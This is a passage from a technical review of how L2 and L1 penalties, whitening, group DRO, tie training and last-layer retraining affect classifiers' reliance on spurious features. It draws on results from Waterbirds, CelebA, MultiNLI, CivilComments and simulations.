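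Their explanation is that the difference between the blue and green channels contains a copy of the picture, positive in blue images and negative in green ones. A network that uses this copy learns a pattern that reverses when the tint changes. The drop was smaller when 10% of the training images were green. So a spurious feature can be a direction in the data that nobody would find by looking for objects that appear together.

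### Statistical skew

In the four-kinds task, the max-margin classifier ignores the background, but a classifier trained by gradient descent for a limited time still relies on it. At the first step all examples have the same loss, so the core and spurious weights grow in the ratio 1 to 2p − 1, where p is the share of examples in which the background matches the label. Later steps correct this only slowly, because the losses and gradients have become small by then. Nagarajan and colleagues call this a statistical skew because it depends on how many examples there are of each kind.

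For the exponential loss exp(−m), which behaves much like logistic loss, they solve the two weights exactly. With very small steps, after a total training time t,

core weight = ½[ln(1 + 2pt) + ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t)]

spurious weight = ½[ln(1 + 2pt) − ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t)]

The spurious weight rises towards ½ ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 1.1 at p = 0.9, and it loses influence only because the core weight keeps growing. At p = 0.9, the ratio of spurious to core weight is 0.17 at t = 1,000 and still 0.08 at t = 1,000,000. At p = 0.99, the ratios at those times are 0.43 and 0.19. The classifier gets all four kinds of example right at these ratios, but it would fail if the background signal later became several times stronger and pointed the wrong way.

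One experiment was designed to isolate this effect in neural networks. It started with a training set in which the spurious feature matched the label no more often than chance, then duplicated the matching examples until they outnumbered the rest by ten to one. Copying examples adds no new points, so the max-margin classifier stays the same. On both digits and CIFAR-10, the networks trained on the duplicated data depended more on the spurious feature than those trained on the balanced data. The CIFAR-10 network trained on balanced data wasn't fully robust either, which suggests that there are other causes in deep networks.

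An L2 penalty can help with this kind of skew. Nagarajan and colleagues recommend weight decay because it greatly speeds up convergence towards the max-margin direction, which is the right one in this task. But the penalty's strength matters, because the solution at a fixed λ isn't the max-margin classifier. At p = 0.9, minimising the average exponential loss plus the L2 penalty gives a spurious-to-core weight ratio of 0.31 at λ = 0.01 and 0.15 at λ = 0.0001. The stronger penalty leaves more of the skew than a thousand units of training without any penalty. Their other remedy is to train on the exceptions more often, which removes the imbalance directly but requires knowing which examples are exceptions.

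The size of the spurious input also affects the early steps. If its values are ±B, its contribution to the score initially grows faster than the core feature's when (2p − 1)B² > 1. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves a similar condition, combining strength and correlation, for neural networks in a regime where they behave almost like linear models. The imbalance can worsen during training when the core pattern is nonlinear. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses a two-layer network trained on labels that depend on whether two inputs differ. A linear spurious feature competes with that pattern and eventually suppresses it.

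### Memorising the exceptions

A classifier with enough inputs can also get the exceptions right without using the core feature. In Sagawa and colleagues' analysis, the inputs are one core feature, one spurious feature and N noise inputs unrelated to the label. Each noise value is tiny, but the squares of an example's N noise values add up to about σ², however large N is. The classifier can memorise an example by giving each noise input a weight equal to its value in that example divided by σ². This raises the example's score by about 1 and adds only about 1/σ² to the sum of squared weights. It hardly changes the other examples' scores, because with many noise inputs, different examples have nearly perpendicular noise.

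Here again, L2 regularisation spreads weight, this time over thousands of meaningless inputs. The L2 penalty for memorising one example stays the same as N grows, whereas an L1 penalty would grow roughly as √N.

The classifier with the smallest L2 norm therefore tends to be the one that memorises the fewest examples. Suppose 5% of 10,000 training examples are exceptions, the spurious feature is almost free of noise, and the core feature has noise of variance 1 around the label. A classifier that relies on the spurious feature must memorise the 500 exceptions, while one that relies on the core feature must memorise at least the 1,600 or so examples in which noise has pushed that feature to the wrong side. The L2 penalty therefore tends to favour the first classifier, which fails on new exceptions because the noise it memorised doesn't recur.

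Sagawa and colleagues prove that under such conditions the max-margin classifier misclassifies at least two-thirds of some group once N is large enough. If the noise inputs are removed and the exceptions get extra weight in the loss, the worst-group error can be below one quarter. The proof needs an extreme imbalance, with at most one exception in about 2,000 examples, but they saw the same pattern in simulations with 10% exceptions. The pattern disappeared when the groups were the same size or when the core feature was about as clean as the spurious one.

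The same pattern appeared in image classifiers trained with extra weight on the small groups. On CelebA, the narrowest network had a worst-group error of 25.6%, while wide networks that fitted every training example had errors above 60%. On Waterbirds, a classifier with 90 random features had a worst-group error of 26.6%, while those large enough to fit every training example had errors of at least 42.4%. Average error improved with size in both cases, so anyone choosing by average error alone would have picked the larger models. Stronger L2 regularisation lowered the large models' worst-group error but raised their average error.

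Giving the exceptions more weight in the loss stops working in large models because it doesn't change the max-margin classifier, which depends only on where the examples lie. Discarding examples from the larger groups does change it, because it leaves fewer examples for a core-based classifier to memorise. Sagawa and colleagues kept 3.4% of the CelebA data, with groups of equal size, and a large network trained on it reached a worst-group error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%. That is better than the best small network trained on all the data, but the method requires group labels for the training data.

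### A perfect core feature and fewer inputs than examples

Sagawa and colleagues' core feature is noisy, so their spurious feature provides some real information in training. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses a task where the core input equals the label y, so it is enough to predict the label by itself. The spurious input equals 10y for 90% of examples and −10y for the rest, and 298 further inputs are pure noise. Logistic regression trained on 1,000 examples, more than three times the number of inputs, classified all of them correctly. On data where the spurious input instead disagreed with the label 90% of the time, its accuracy was below 40%.

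This is the four-kinds task that the max-margin classifier solves, with noise inputs added. The noise inputs let the classifier memorise the exceptions using small weights. Suppose there are 10 exceptions and about 300 noise inputs, and the weights on those inputs are the sum of the exceptions' noise values, each multiplied by its label. These weights raise every exception's score by around 300 units but move the other scores by only about 55 units in either direction. A classifier can therefore get the exceptions right without misclassifying the majority, which it already classifies correctly through the spurious input.

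Puli and colleagues prove that the max-margin classifier then depends more on the spurious input than on the core one, provided there are few exceptions, enough noise inputs and a large enough spurious input. The proof allows fewer inputs than examples. They object that Nagarajan and colleagues prove only that the spurious weight is above zero. This need not cause errors, and Puli and colleagues give an example in which it causes none. Their own result implies that the classifier does no better than chance on new exceptions. But it relies on the spurious input being much larger than the core input, and standardising the inputs would remove most of that difference.

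The proposed remedy is to aim for the same signed score on every training example. In the synthetic task, a classifier that achieves this must use only the core input, as long as there are more examples than inputs. Squared loss is lowest when every signed score is 1, so ordinary least squares would solve this task exactly.

One of Puli and colleagues' methods adds a penalty on the squared score, f(x)², to the logistic loss. This penalises large predictions directly, whereas the L2 penalty on weights allows a large prediction made up of many small weights. The change raised worst-group accuracy from 70.8% to 80.5% on Waterbirds, from 72.8% to 81.4% on CelebA, and from 60.1% to 69.9% on CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled as toxic or not. Each figure is an average of only two runs, and for standard training on CelebA the two runs had a standard deviation of 9 points. The improvement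 was still 7 to 13 points when they chose the settings without using group labels.

### When fitting every example rules out a robust classifier

Changing the margin or the penalty doesn't always help. *Malign Overfitting* (Wald, Yona and colleagues, 2022) proves that in some problems every method that separates the training data with a positive margin fails, including methods designed to ignore spurious features.

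In their problem, the data come from two sources, such as two hospitals, and have many more inputs than examples. Each example is the sum of a core signal in one direction, a spurious signal in another and Gaussian noise. The spurious signal has full strength in the first source and a different strength, possibly zero, in the second. After training, it can take any strength, including fully reversed. Wald and colleagues choose the two directions at random and prove that, with at least 99% probability, any classifier that separates the training data is wrong at least half the time for some strength of the spurious signal.

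With so many inputs, a learning algorithm can learn about the two directions only from the training examples, so its weights are in effect a weighted sum of those examples. Each example's score depends mainly on its own share in that sum. To classify every example correctly by some margin, the classifier must give enough weight to the examples from the first source, which adds their spurious signal to its weights. Examples from the second source can't cancel that signal if they don't contain it. A robust classifier that separates the data exists, but no algorithm can reliably tell it apart from the other classifiers that do so.

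An algorithm that doesn't have to fit every training example can succeed. Wald and colleagues fit one classifier per source on half of the data. On the other half, they combine the two classifiers' scores using only two weights, which are too few to memorise the examples. They choose the weights so that positive examples get the same average score in both sources. When the second source has no spurious signal, this condition removes the first classifier from the combination.

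In simulations with 800 examples from one source and 100 from the other, five existing methods for ignoring spurious features beat standard training when the number of inputs was small. Once there were enough inputs to fit every example, these methods lost their advantage, while the two-stage method kept working. On Waterbirds, a penalty meant to equalise how often the classifier missed positive examples on the two backgrounds stopped working at about 1,000 features. In the two-stage method, the same penalty reduced the gap by about 20% at every number of features tested.

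The theorem covers minimum-L1 classifiers as well as max-margin ones, but only because the core direction is random and so involves nearly all of the inputs. It doesn't cover the 1-against-100 example, because the core feature there is a single input and the L1 classifier fits every training example using that input alone.

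## Regression with a spurious feature as the penalty is varied

In the 1-against-100 example, a stronger penalty shrank every weight by the same factor, so the spurious inputs always supplied 80% of the score. This happened only because all the training examples lay on one line. In most data, the division of weight between core and spurious features depends on λ. Bombari and Mondelli (2025) worked out this dependence in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*.

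Each input in their model has d core features, x, and d spurious features, s. In a photograph of a boat, x could be the boat and s the water around it. The outcome y is a weighted sum of the core features plus noise. The spurious features correlate with x, and therefore with y, but add no information about y beyond what x gives. Ridge regression fits weights to all 2d features.

To measure reliance on s, Bombari and Mondelli keep the water but replace the boat with an unrelated object x̃, such as a truck from another picture. Their measure is the covariance between the model's output for this mixed input and the label of the original picture:

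C(λ) = Cov(f(x̃, s), y)

The truck is unrelated to the original label, so any covariance with that label must come from the water. For a linear model, C is the sum over the spurious features of each feature's weight times its covariance with y. If outputs and labels both have variance 1, the squared error on mixed inputs is at least 2 − 2√(1 − C²), which is about C² when C is small.

### Why reliance rises before it falls

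Without a penalty, and with more examples than features, C is zero on average because least squares recovers the true weights apart from noise. This holds only if s adds no information about y. In Arjovsky and colleagues' small example, the outcome produced the spurious measurement, and least squares gave that measurement most of the weight.

With a penalty, and with many examples and features, C is close to

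C(λ) ≈ [(Σ + τI)⁻¹a] · Pa

Here the vector a contains the covariance of each feature with the label, and Σ contains the covariances among the features. The term in square brackets is the vector of average ridge weights. P sets the core entries of a to zero, so only the spurious features contribute. The effective penalty τ equals λ when data are unlimited. With n examples, it is larger by a factor of at most 1/(1 − 2d/n).

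For one core feature with a true weight of 1 and one spurious feature, both with variance 1 and correlated at ρ, the formula becomes

C = τρ² / ((1 + τ)² − ρ²)

This rises from zero until τ = √(1 − ρ²) and then falls. At ρ = 0.95 the peak is at τ = 0.31, which fits the earlier table for two near-copies, where the weight on x₂ also rose and then fell.

C rises at first because, as with the near-copies, some weight on the spurious feature makes up for the shrunken core weight. Under a much stronger penalty, all the weights shrink towards zero and C shrinks with them. That later fall doesn't help a classifier, because the ratio of spurious to core weight keeps rising with τ.

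The first small increase in λ lowers ordinary test error, for the reason Hoerl and Kennard gave, but also increases reliance on the spurious feature. Bombari and Mondelli prove that the λ with the lowest test error lies in the range where C is still rising, provided the core features are uncorrelated with equal variance and there are enough examples. Their bound on the number of examples is very cautious. It would require about 230,000 for their own simulation, but the pattern was already visible with 2,000.

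That simulation has 400 core and 400 spurious features. Only one core feature affects the outcome, with a true weight of 1. Its spurious counterpart has twice the variance and correlates with it at 0.87. The table applies their formulas to this case with 2,000 examples and extends the calculation to new data in which core and spurious features are independent. The weights are averages for that core feature and its counterpart, and the errors exclude noise in the outcome.

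| λ | Core weight | Spurious weight | C(λ) | Excess error, correlation intact | Excess error, correlation broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| 0.01 | 0.94 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| 0.035 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.66 | 0.87 |

Ordinary error is lowest near λ = 0.1, where C has reached two-thirds of its peak. A weak penalty also helps after the correlation breaks, because it reduces the noise in the 800 fitted weights. The best λ is then about 0.035, and the benefit has almost disappeared by λ = 0.1. At λ = 0.57 the model still predicts slightly better than least squares while the correlation holds, but much worse once it breaks.

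### Simple features and wide models

C is larger when the core features nearly determine the spurious ones. It is also larger when the spurious features vary mostly along a few directions with large eigenvalues. Bombari and Mondelli call such features simple. Water or sky is simple in this sense because its pixels get lighter and darker together from one picture to the next. Ridge shrinks weights least along such directions, so a simple spurious feature can easily replace part of the core signal. With one core feature, one spurious feature, a correlation of 0.8 and τ = 0.1, C rises from 0.04 to 0.11 and then 0.14 as the spurious feature's variance rises from 0.1 to 1 and then 10.

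They tested this on 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures of boats and trucks, treating the central 22 × 22 pixels as the object and the border as the background. Adding random noise to the border spread its variance more evenly over many directions. They then fitted ridge regression with λ = 1 and measured C by shuffling the centres among the borders. Simpler borders gave a higher C and a lower ordinary test error, while error on the shuffled pictures rose with C. But the noise also hid the background, which weakened its correlation with the object, so this experiment can't separate the effect of simplicity from that of correlation. In Gaussian simulations, they varied the two separately and found that each had an effect.

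Wide models rely on spurious features even at λ = 0. When Bombari and Mondelli trained a two-layer network on the boats and trucks, and on handwritten digits whose colour usually matched the digit, C stayed well above zero with almost no penalty. They explain this with a random-features model, in which the first layer has fixed random weights and training fits only the p output weights. When p is much larger than n, this model makes nearly the same predictions as linear ridge regression with penalty

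λ̃ = (2d/n)(μ̃²/μ₁²) + (2d/p)(λ/μ₁²)

where μ₁² is the strength of the linear part of the activation function (the nonlinear step after the first layer) and μ̃² is the strength of the rest. The first term remains when λ is zero. It arises because the nonlinear part mainly adds a constant to each example's similarity with itself, and a ridge penalty does the same.

With 400 features of each kind and 2,000 examples, the common tanh activation gives an effective penalty of about 0.05, which corresponds to a C of about 0.16 in the table's setting. An almost linear activation gives a penalty of 0.005, at which C was close to zero. The theorem covers only models whose first layer stays random, so it doesn't apply to networks that learn their own features.

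### Patterns that appear in only a few examples

Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, found that the penalty had the opposite effect. They added a fixed pattern, such as a small square in a corner or faint noise over the whole picture, to a few training images of one class. They then added the same pattern to test images and counted how often it raised the predicted probability of that class by more than 0.1. With the strongest noise pattern, adding it to just one to three training images out of 50,000 or more produced a clear effect on all three datasets they tried.

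Natural backgrounds could have the same effect. In each of nine trials on photographs, the training data included ten pictures of one class in a setting, such as autumn, that appeared nowhere else in the data. In five of the trials, these pictures significantly increased the number of other objects in that setting that the network misclassified as that class.

Weight decay reduced the effect. At a suitable strength, the pattern affected predictions on fewer test images, and accuracy on marked images rose with little loss on clean ones. Adding noise to the inputs also worked, but limiting the size of the gradient at each training step helped only when it also lowered accuracy. No method removed the effect completely.

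In a linear model, ridge shrinks the weight on a rare feature more than the weight on an equally strong common one. Suppose a pattern appears in a share γ of the training examples and its squared pixel values sum to a². If we ignore its overlap with other features, ridge keeps a fraction γa²/(γa² + λ) of its least-squares weight. At λ = 0.001, a single bright pixel in three of 60,000 images keeps 5%, while the same pixel in half of the images keeps 99.8%. The penalty on a given weight is the same in both cases, but a small weight on the common pixel can lower the loss on thousands of images, while the rare pixel needs a large weight to help much with only three.

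The same calculation may explain why Yang and colleagues found that networks learned scattered patterns more easily than compact ones. Noise with values between 0 and 1 over all 784 pixels of a digit image has an a² of about 261, so ridge keeps 93% of the weight on this noise even when only three images contain it.

The two studies also differ in why the model uses the spurious feature. In Bombari and Mondelli's regression, the spurious weight compensates for core weights that the penalty has shrunk, so a stronger penalty at first increases the need for it. In the rare case, the spurious weight helps to fit a handful of examples that the other features fit imperfectly, which is useful even without a penalty. Raising λ then mainly increases the penalty on this large weight until it outweighs the improvement in fit.

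### When the loss depends on the worst group

The effect of a penalty also depends on the loss it is added to. In the paper that introduced Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues compared standard training, which minimises average loss, with group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), which minimises the loss of the group whose loss is currently highest and requires a group label for every training example. They trained image networks with the usual λ of 0.0001 and with much stronger penalties, 1.0 for Waterbirds and 0.1 for CelebA.

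| Test accuracy | Standard training, usual penalty | Standard training, strong penalty | Group DRO, usual penalty | Group DRO, strong penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, average | 97.3% | 95.7% | 97.4% | 96.6% |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 60.0% | 21.3% | 76.9% | 84.6% |
| CelebA, average | 94.8% | 95.8% | 94.7% | 93.5% |
| CelebA, worst group | 41.1% | 37.8% | 41.1% | 86.7% |

At the usual penalty, the networks fit almost every training example. Every group's loss is then close to zero, so the two objectives differ little, and on CelebA they gave the same worst-group accuracy. A strong penalty makes a perfect fit impossible, so the network has to make some errors. Average loss rises least when these errors fall in small groups. For example, 56 of the 4,795 Waterbirds training images show waterbirds on land, so misclassifying all of them lowers average accuracy by 1.2 percentage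 points. With the strong penalty, networks given standard training classified 35.7% of their worst group correctly, even on the training images.

Group DRO minimises the loss on the worst-performing group, so it can't give up accuracy there to fit the other groups better, and worst-group training accuracy stayed at 97.5%. The strong penalty also narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy, so most of this accuracy carried over to new images. The penalty therefore limits how much the network can fit, and the objective determines which examples it fits poorly. In a third task, judging whether one sentence contradicts another, a stronger L2 penalty didn't help group DRO, but stopping training early raised worst-group accuracy from 66.4% to 77.7%.

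### Choosing λ on data with the same correlation

In the simulation above, cross-validation on data with the correlation intact would pick a λ of about 0.1, although 0.035 would be better once the correlation breaks. On CelebA, standard training with the strong penalty had the higher average accuracy and the lower worst-group accuracy, so anyone choosing between those two networks by average accuracy would have picked the one that did worse on the smallest groups. In all three datasets that Wang and Culotta tested, the best penalty for edited reviews was ten times weaker than the best penalty for the originals.

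More held-out data of the same kind doesn't solve this, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. Rare patterns are even harder to notice. For all of Yang and colleagues' digit networks, accuracy on clean images stayed between 97.6% and 98.3%, however many training images contained the pattern.

Held-out examples that break the correlation reveal the harm, but someone has to identify the spurious feature and label it. Even then, tuning may help little. Sagawa and colleagues chose the penalty and stopping time by worst-group accuracy on held-out data, but standard training still reached only 63.7% accuracy on the worst group in Waterbirds and 47.8% in CelebA. Group DRO, tuned the same way, reached 91.4% and 88.9%.

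### Penalising only the spurious directions

Extra training data can help distinguish core from spurious features, which an ordinary L2 penalty can't do. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) studies language models trained on pairs of responses in which one is marked as better. In the paper's simplified model, this training is logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' features. Quality is the core feature, while length and agreement with the user are typical spurious ones.

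A spurious feature can get weight because preferred responses have more of it on average, or because it correlates with the core features. Without a penalty, these two influences cancel exactly in Bombari and Mondelli's setting, as they do with the two near-copies. In general they don't cancel, and then collecting more pairs from the same source doesn't remove the spurious weight.

The proposed remedy adds ties, which are pairs of equally good responses that differ in spurious features, and labels a random response in each pair as better. If a model's scores for the two responses differ by m, its average loss on the tie is 0.69 at m = 0 and 1.13 at m = 2. Training on ties therefore pushes the scores together, which it can do only by changing the spurious weights because the core features already match. For small score differences, this works like an L2 penalty on the spurious weights alone.

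Penalising x₂ alone has a different effect from raising λ, which penalises both inputs. Ridge with λ = 0.5 gives a weight of 0.27 to x₁, the cause, and 0.21 to x₂, its near-copy. Adding a penalty of 5 on x₂ alone changes these weights to 0.38 and 0.03, whereas raising the penalty on both inputs by 5 reduces each weight to about 0.08.

How much ties help depends on how many there are and how strongly they differ. If spurious differences have five times as much variance in ties as in ordinary pairs, the theory predicts that the spurious weights will be at most 64% of their former size with 10% ties, and at most 32% with 30% ties. Moya and colleagues also found lower spurious weights in experiments with about 10% ties. In a small neural network, accuracy on pairs with the correlation reversed stayed near 25% however much ordinary data they added, but rose to about 70% when a quarter of the pairs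 were ties.

They also trained a language model to choose between hotels, where details such as lobby size correlated with quality in training. Ties left ordinary accuracy at 92% but raised accuracy from 74% to 83% when the correlation disappeared and from 64% to 87% when it reversed. Accuracy can be higher under reversal because a small weight on a feature that always points the wrong way lowers every score a little, while an unrelated feature adds noise that can change a score's sign.

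A tie has no effect if the model already scores its two items equally, and ties with large score differences usually have the most effect. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, therefore trained a model on ordinary pairs first and then selected the ties with the largest differences. With 500 ties and the correlation reversed, selection gave 92.1% accuracy on a hotel task, compared with 74.6% for randomly chosen ties. On a task where the number of emojis was the spurious feature, the figures were 68.4% and 59.3%.

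These experiments used artificial correlations, so the researchers knew which features to vary. With natural data, someone has to judge that two responses are equally good, and that judgement may be biased. In a discussion of the post *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a commenter raised the case where people can assess only how good a response looks after careful study. The person who replied agreed that ties would then reduce the weight on what looks good at a glance, but could not take the model beyond what looks good to a careful judge.

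## Linear probes on image and language models

A linear probe is a linear classifier fitted to the internal activations of a trained network. The network turns each photograph or passage of text into a long list of numbers, which the probe uses as features. ResNet-50, a common image network, produces 2,048 numbers per picture, many of them correlated. The usual probe is logistic regression with an L2 penalty, so probes are a direct test of how this penalty affects correlated features. The activations stay fixed during fitting, so any difference between two probes must come from the penalty, the preprocessing or the examples.

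A classifier can rely on a spurious feature even when the activations describe the core feature well. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds in the standard way, and it classified 73.8% of its worst group correctly. When they replaced the backgrounds of the test pictures with plain grey, the same network reached 93.7%. Another network, trained only on birds against their usual backgrounds, scored 38.4% on the ordinary pictures and 94% on the grey ones. The last layer of such a network is a linear classifier on the activations, so most of the fault lay in that layer's weights.

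### The penalty in terms of variance

Holstege and colleagues explain these weights by rewriting the L2 penalty. Take the principal components of the activations as directions, let e be the variance along one of them (its eigenvalue), and let u be the probe's weight along it. The contributions of that direction to the scores then have a standard deviation of v = u√e. A rotation doesn't change the sum of squared weights, so

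w₁² + … + wₚ² = v₁²/e₁ + v₂²/e₂ + … + vₚ²/eₚ

A contribution of a given size therefore adds one hundredth as much to the penalty along a direction with variance 100 as along one with variance 1. The identity holds for the max-margin classifier and for any fixed λ. In the example of the two near-copies, the shared direction had an eigenvalue of 1.95 and the difference direction had one of 0.05, so the same contribution added 39 times as much to the penalty along the difference direction, which held the information about the cause.

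Holstege and colleagues measure how far a classifier follows this preference by dividing the variance of its scores by the sum of its squared weights. They call a classifier with a high ratio simple, in much the same sense as Bombari and Mondelli. The preference does harm only when the spurious feature lies along high-variance directions and the core feature doesn't. It would protect the classifier if the positions were reversed.

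### What whitening changes

Whitening rotates the inputs onto their principal components and divides each component by its standard deviation, so the components are uncorrelated and every direction has variance 1. An L2 penalty applied afterwards, v₁² + … + vₚ², no longer favours high-variance directions.

Standardising leaves the correlations in place, and the two near-copies already had equal variances, so it would not change their eigenvalues. Standardising also depends on which inputs form the axes, so replacing two activations with their sum and difference would change a standardised fit. A fit after whitening gives the same predictions under any invertible linear mixing of the inputs.

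For the near-copies, whitening stops ridge from spreading weight. With λ = 0.5, ridge on the whitened inputs keeps two-thirds of the least-squares weight along each direction, so x₁ gets 0.40 and x₂ gets 0. The excess error is 0.04 whether or not the correlation holds, whereas ordinary ridge's excess error rose from 0.022 to 0.156 when the correlation broke.

These figures assume unlimited data. In a finite sample, the whitened fit has the same direction as least squares, so it brings back the instability that Hoerl and Kennard set out to reduce. The small chance change that moved the least-squares weights to 1.00 and −0.40 would move the whitened ridge weights to 0.67 and −0.27. With 50 observations, the average excess error after the break is about 0.16 with or without whitening. With 500 observations, it is 0.05 with whitening and still 0.16 without. Whitening is a bad idea for the two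 thermometers, where equal weights are correct. Across samples of 50, the gap between their weights would have a standard deviation of 0.48 with whitening, compared with 0.07 for ordinary ridge.

The instability is worst when there are about as many inputs as examples. Some directions then happen by chance to have almost no variance in the sample, and whitening multiplies them by very large factors. Holstege and colleagues demonstrate this with 1,000 artificial examples. The core input is close to ±1. The spurious input is five times as large and agrees with the label for 90% of the training examples but only half of the test examples. The remaining inputs are pure noise, and their number varies.

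Without whitening, accuracy on the test data fell as the number of noise inputs grew, because these inputs again let the classifier memorise the exceptions. With whitening, accuracy was nearly perfect as long as there were clearly fewer noise inputs than examples. It dropped sharply when there were about as many noise inputs as examples, and recovered once the noise inputs far outnumbered the examples.

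Their theorem for the case with more noise inputs than examples gives the sizes of these effects. In the limit of large samples, the core input contributes about 0.97 to a score and the spurious input 0.02. With 2,000 noise inputs, the noise inputs' combined contribution to a new example's score has a standard deviation of 0.1. With 1,010, the standard deviation is about 1, roughly as large as the core input's contribution.

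The proof also shows that, on whitened data, the max-margin rule minimises the average squared score while keeping every signed score at 1 or above. With enough inputs and classes of equal size, this rule gives every training example a signed score of exactly 1, the target Puli and colleagues recommended. It is then also the least-squares solution with the smallest L2 norm on the original, centred inputs, so switching from logistic to squared loss would give the same classifier without whitening.

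To limit the inflation of noise, Holstege and colleagues replace the sample variances with estimates adjusted for the number of inputs and examples. This correction made little difference on real data, and the slight gains in average accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA were not statistically significant.

### Birds, portraits and sentence pairs

Holstege and colleagues then tested whitening on two image datasets, Waterbirds and CelebA, and one text dataset, MultiNLI. The task in MultiNLI is to judge whether the second of two sentences contradicts the first, follows from it or does neither. Words such as "no" and "never" are the spurious feature, because they appear more often in contradictions. The researchers fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on each image dataset and the language model BERT on MultiNLI. They then fitted L2-penalised logistic regression to the final activations and chose λ by held-out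 accuracy averaged over the classes. The procedure used no labels for the spurious feature.

On Waterbirds, whitening raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 percentage points over no preprocessing and by 23.6 points over standardising. It also improved worst-group accuracy significantly on CelebA, but the differences on MultiNLI were not significant. Accuracy averaged equally over the groups also rose on both image sets, so the worst group's gain was not offset by losses in the others. Newer networks gave similar results, except that standardising did about as well as whitening on CelebA. The results for these networks are averages over only three training runs each, compared with ten for ResNet-50.

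Holstege and colleagues' explanation is that whitening makes the classifier less simple. Without preprocessing, the fitted probes followed the directions with the largest eigenvalues, and after whitening they followed directions with much smaller eigenvalues. The MultiNLI results fit this explanation if negation words don't lie along high-variance directions. Holstege and colleagues add that negation may help in judging some sentence pairs, in which case it is wrong to treat it as purely spurious.

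Simplicity can't be the whole explanation, however. Standardising also made the probes less simple than they were without preprocessing, yet it lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by about 10 points. Accuracy depends partly on which of the smaller directions gain weight, and the ratio of score variance to squared weights doesn't measure that. In the example with one strong feature and a hundred weak ones, standardising did harm because it enlarged the weak spurious inputs. Something similar may happen with activations, though the Waterbirds result alone can't establish it.

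Whitening relies on the assumption that high-variance directions are more likely to be spurious, which Holstege and colleagues name as the method's main limitation. It also does not address the other causes of reliance on spurious features, such as the skews that Nagarajan and colleagues described.

### Retraining the last layer on balanced data

Kirichenko and colleagues kept the activations unchanged and changed the examples used to fit the last layer. Their method, deep feature reweighting (DFR), discards the last layer of a trained network and fits a new one on a small held-out set with equal numbers of examples from every group. Label and background are then uncorrelated in the data that determine the new weights, but someone has to label the groups first.

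Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds, from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA, from 65.9% to 74.7% on MultiNLI and from 55.6% to 70.1% on CivilComments. Average accuracy fell by less than 1 point on MultiNLI and by 4 to 5 points on the other three datasets. These results are close to those of group DRO, which uses more group labels.

Retraining also repaired networks whose original last layer was much worse. On Waterbirds, increasing the network's weight decay tenfold lowered its worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 24.1%, but a new last layer brought it back up to 88.0%. (Without random cropping and flipping of the training pictures, the same increase in weight decay lowered it only from 73.4% to 66.4%.)

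The method can recover only what the activations contain. To test this, Kirichenko and colleagues made pictures with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a harder image in the bottom half that determined the label. When the digit agreed with the label in every training picture, the networks ignored the bottom half and got 0% of the worst group right. A new last layer could still identify the bottom half well when it showed another digit or a piece of clothing, but not when it showed a car or a truck. If the digit disagreed with the label in 1% of the training pictures, a new last layer did almost as well as a network trained without the spurious digit, even for cars and trucks.

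### L1 or L2 for the new layer

The original DFR uses an L1 penalty on standardised activations. Waterbirds provided only about 500 balanced examples for 2,048 activations, and Kirichenko and colleagues wanted the probe to drop irrelevant activations. Ng's results favour L1 here if only a few of the activations matter. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues kept the L1 penalty in a follow-up, *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022), and chose its strength from the same list of values.

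Leaving out the L1 penalty lowered worst-group accuracy from 92.9% to 87.7% on Waterbirds and from 88.3% to 86.0% on CelebA. This suggests that the L1 penalty helped, but it doesn't show how a carefully chosen L2 penalty would have done. Kirichenko and colleagues used L2 in a separate experiment on photographs with swapped backgrounds, where they had tens of thousands of examples and considered L1 unnecessary.

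LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, come closer to comparing L1 and L2 penalties directly. Their version of DFR uses an L2 penalty of fixed strength, while the original uses L1. Their version's worst-group accuracy was higher than the original's on Waterbirds (92.4% against 91.1%) and CivilComments (81.8% against 78.8%), and lower on CelebA (87.0% against 89.4%) and MultiNLI (70.8% against 72.6%). The two versions also differ in how they balance the groups and fit the weights, so the penalty may not have caused any of these gaps.

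LaBonte and colleagues also tried both penalties within their own procedure and found similar performance. They believe this is because an L1 penalty doesn't set weights to exactly zero when training uses ordinary gradient steps. If they are right, their comparison never included a truly sparse probe, so it doesn't show whether sparsity would have helped.

The composition of the retraining data had a much larger effect. The table gives worst-group accuracy for new last layers that LaBonte and colleagues fitted with the same L2 penalty.

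| Held-out data for retraining | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbalanced | 88.0% | 41.9% | 57.6% | 64.6% |
| Equal classes | 92.6% | 73.7% | 80.4% | 64.7% |
| Equal groups | 92.4% | 87.0% | 81.8% | 70.8% |

Results on Waterbirds are good in every row because its held-out set already shows each kind of bird equally often on land and water. Balancing the classes does not help on MultiNLI because they were already balanced. On CelebA, where blond men are rare, balancing the classes accounts for about 70% of the improvement, and balancing the groups accounts for the rest.

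There don't need to be many unusual examples. LaBonte and colleagues varied the share of worst-group examples while keeping the total number of examples constant. Averaged over the four datasets, the first quarter of the worst-group examples produced two-thirds of the gain over standard training.

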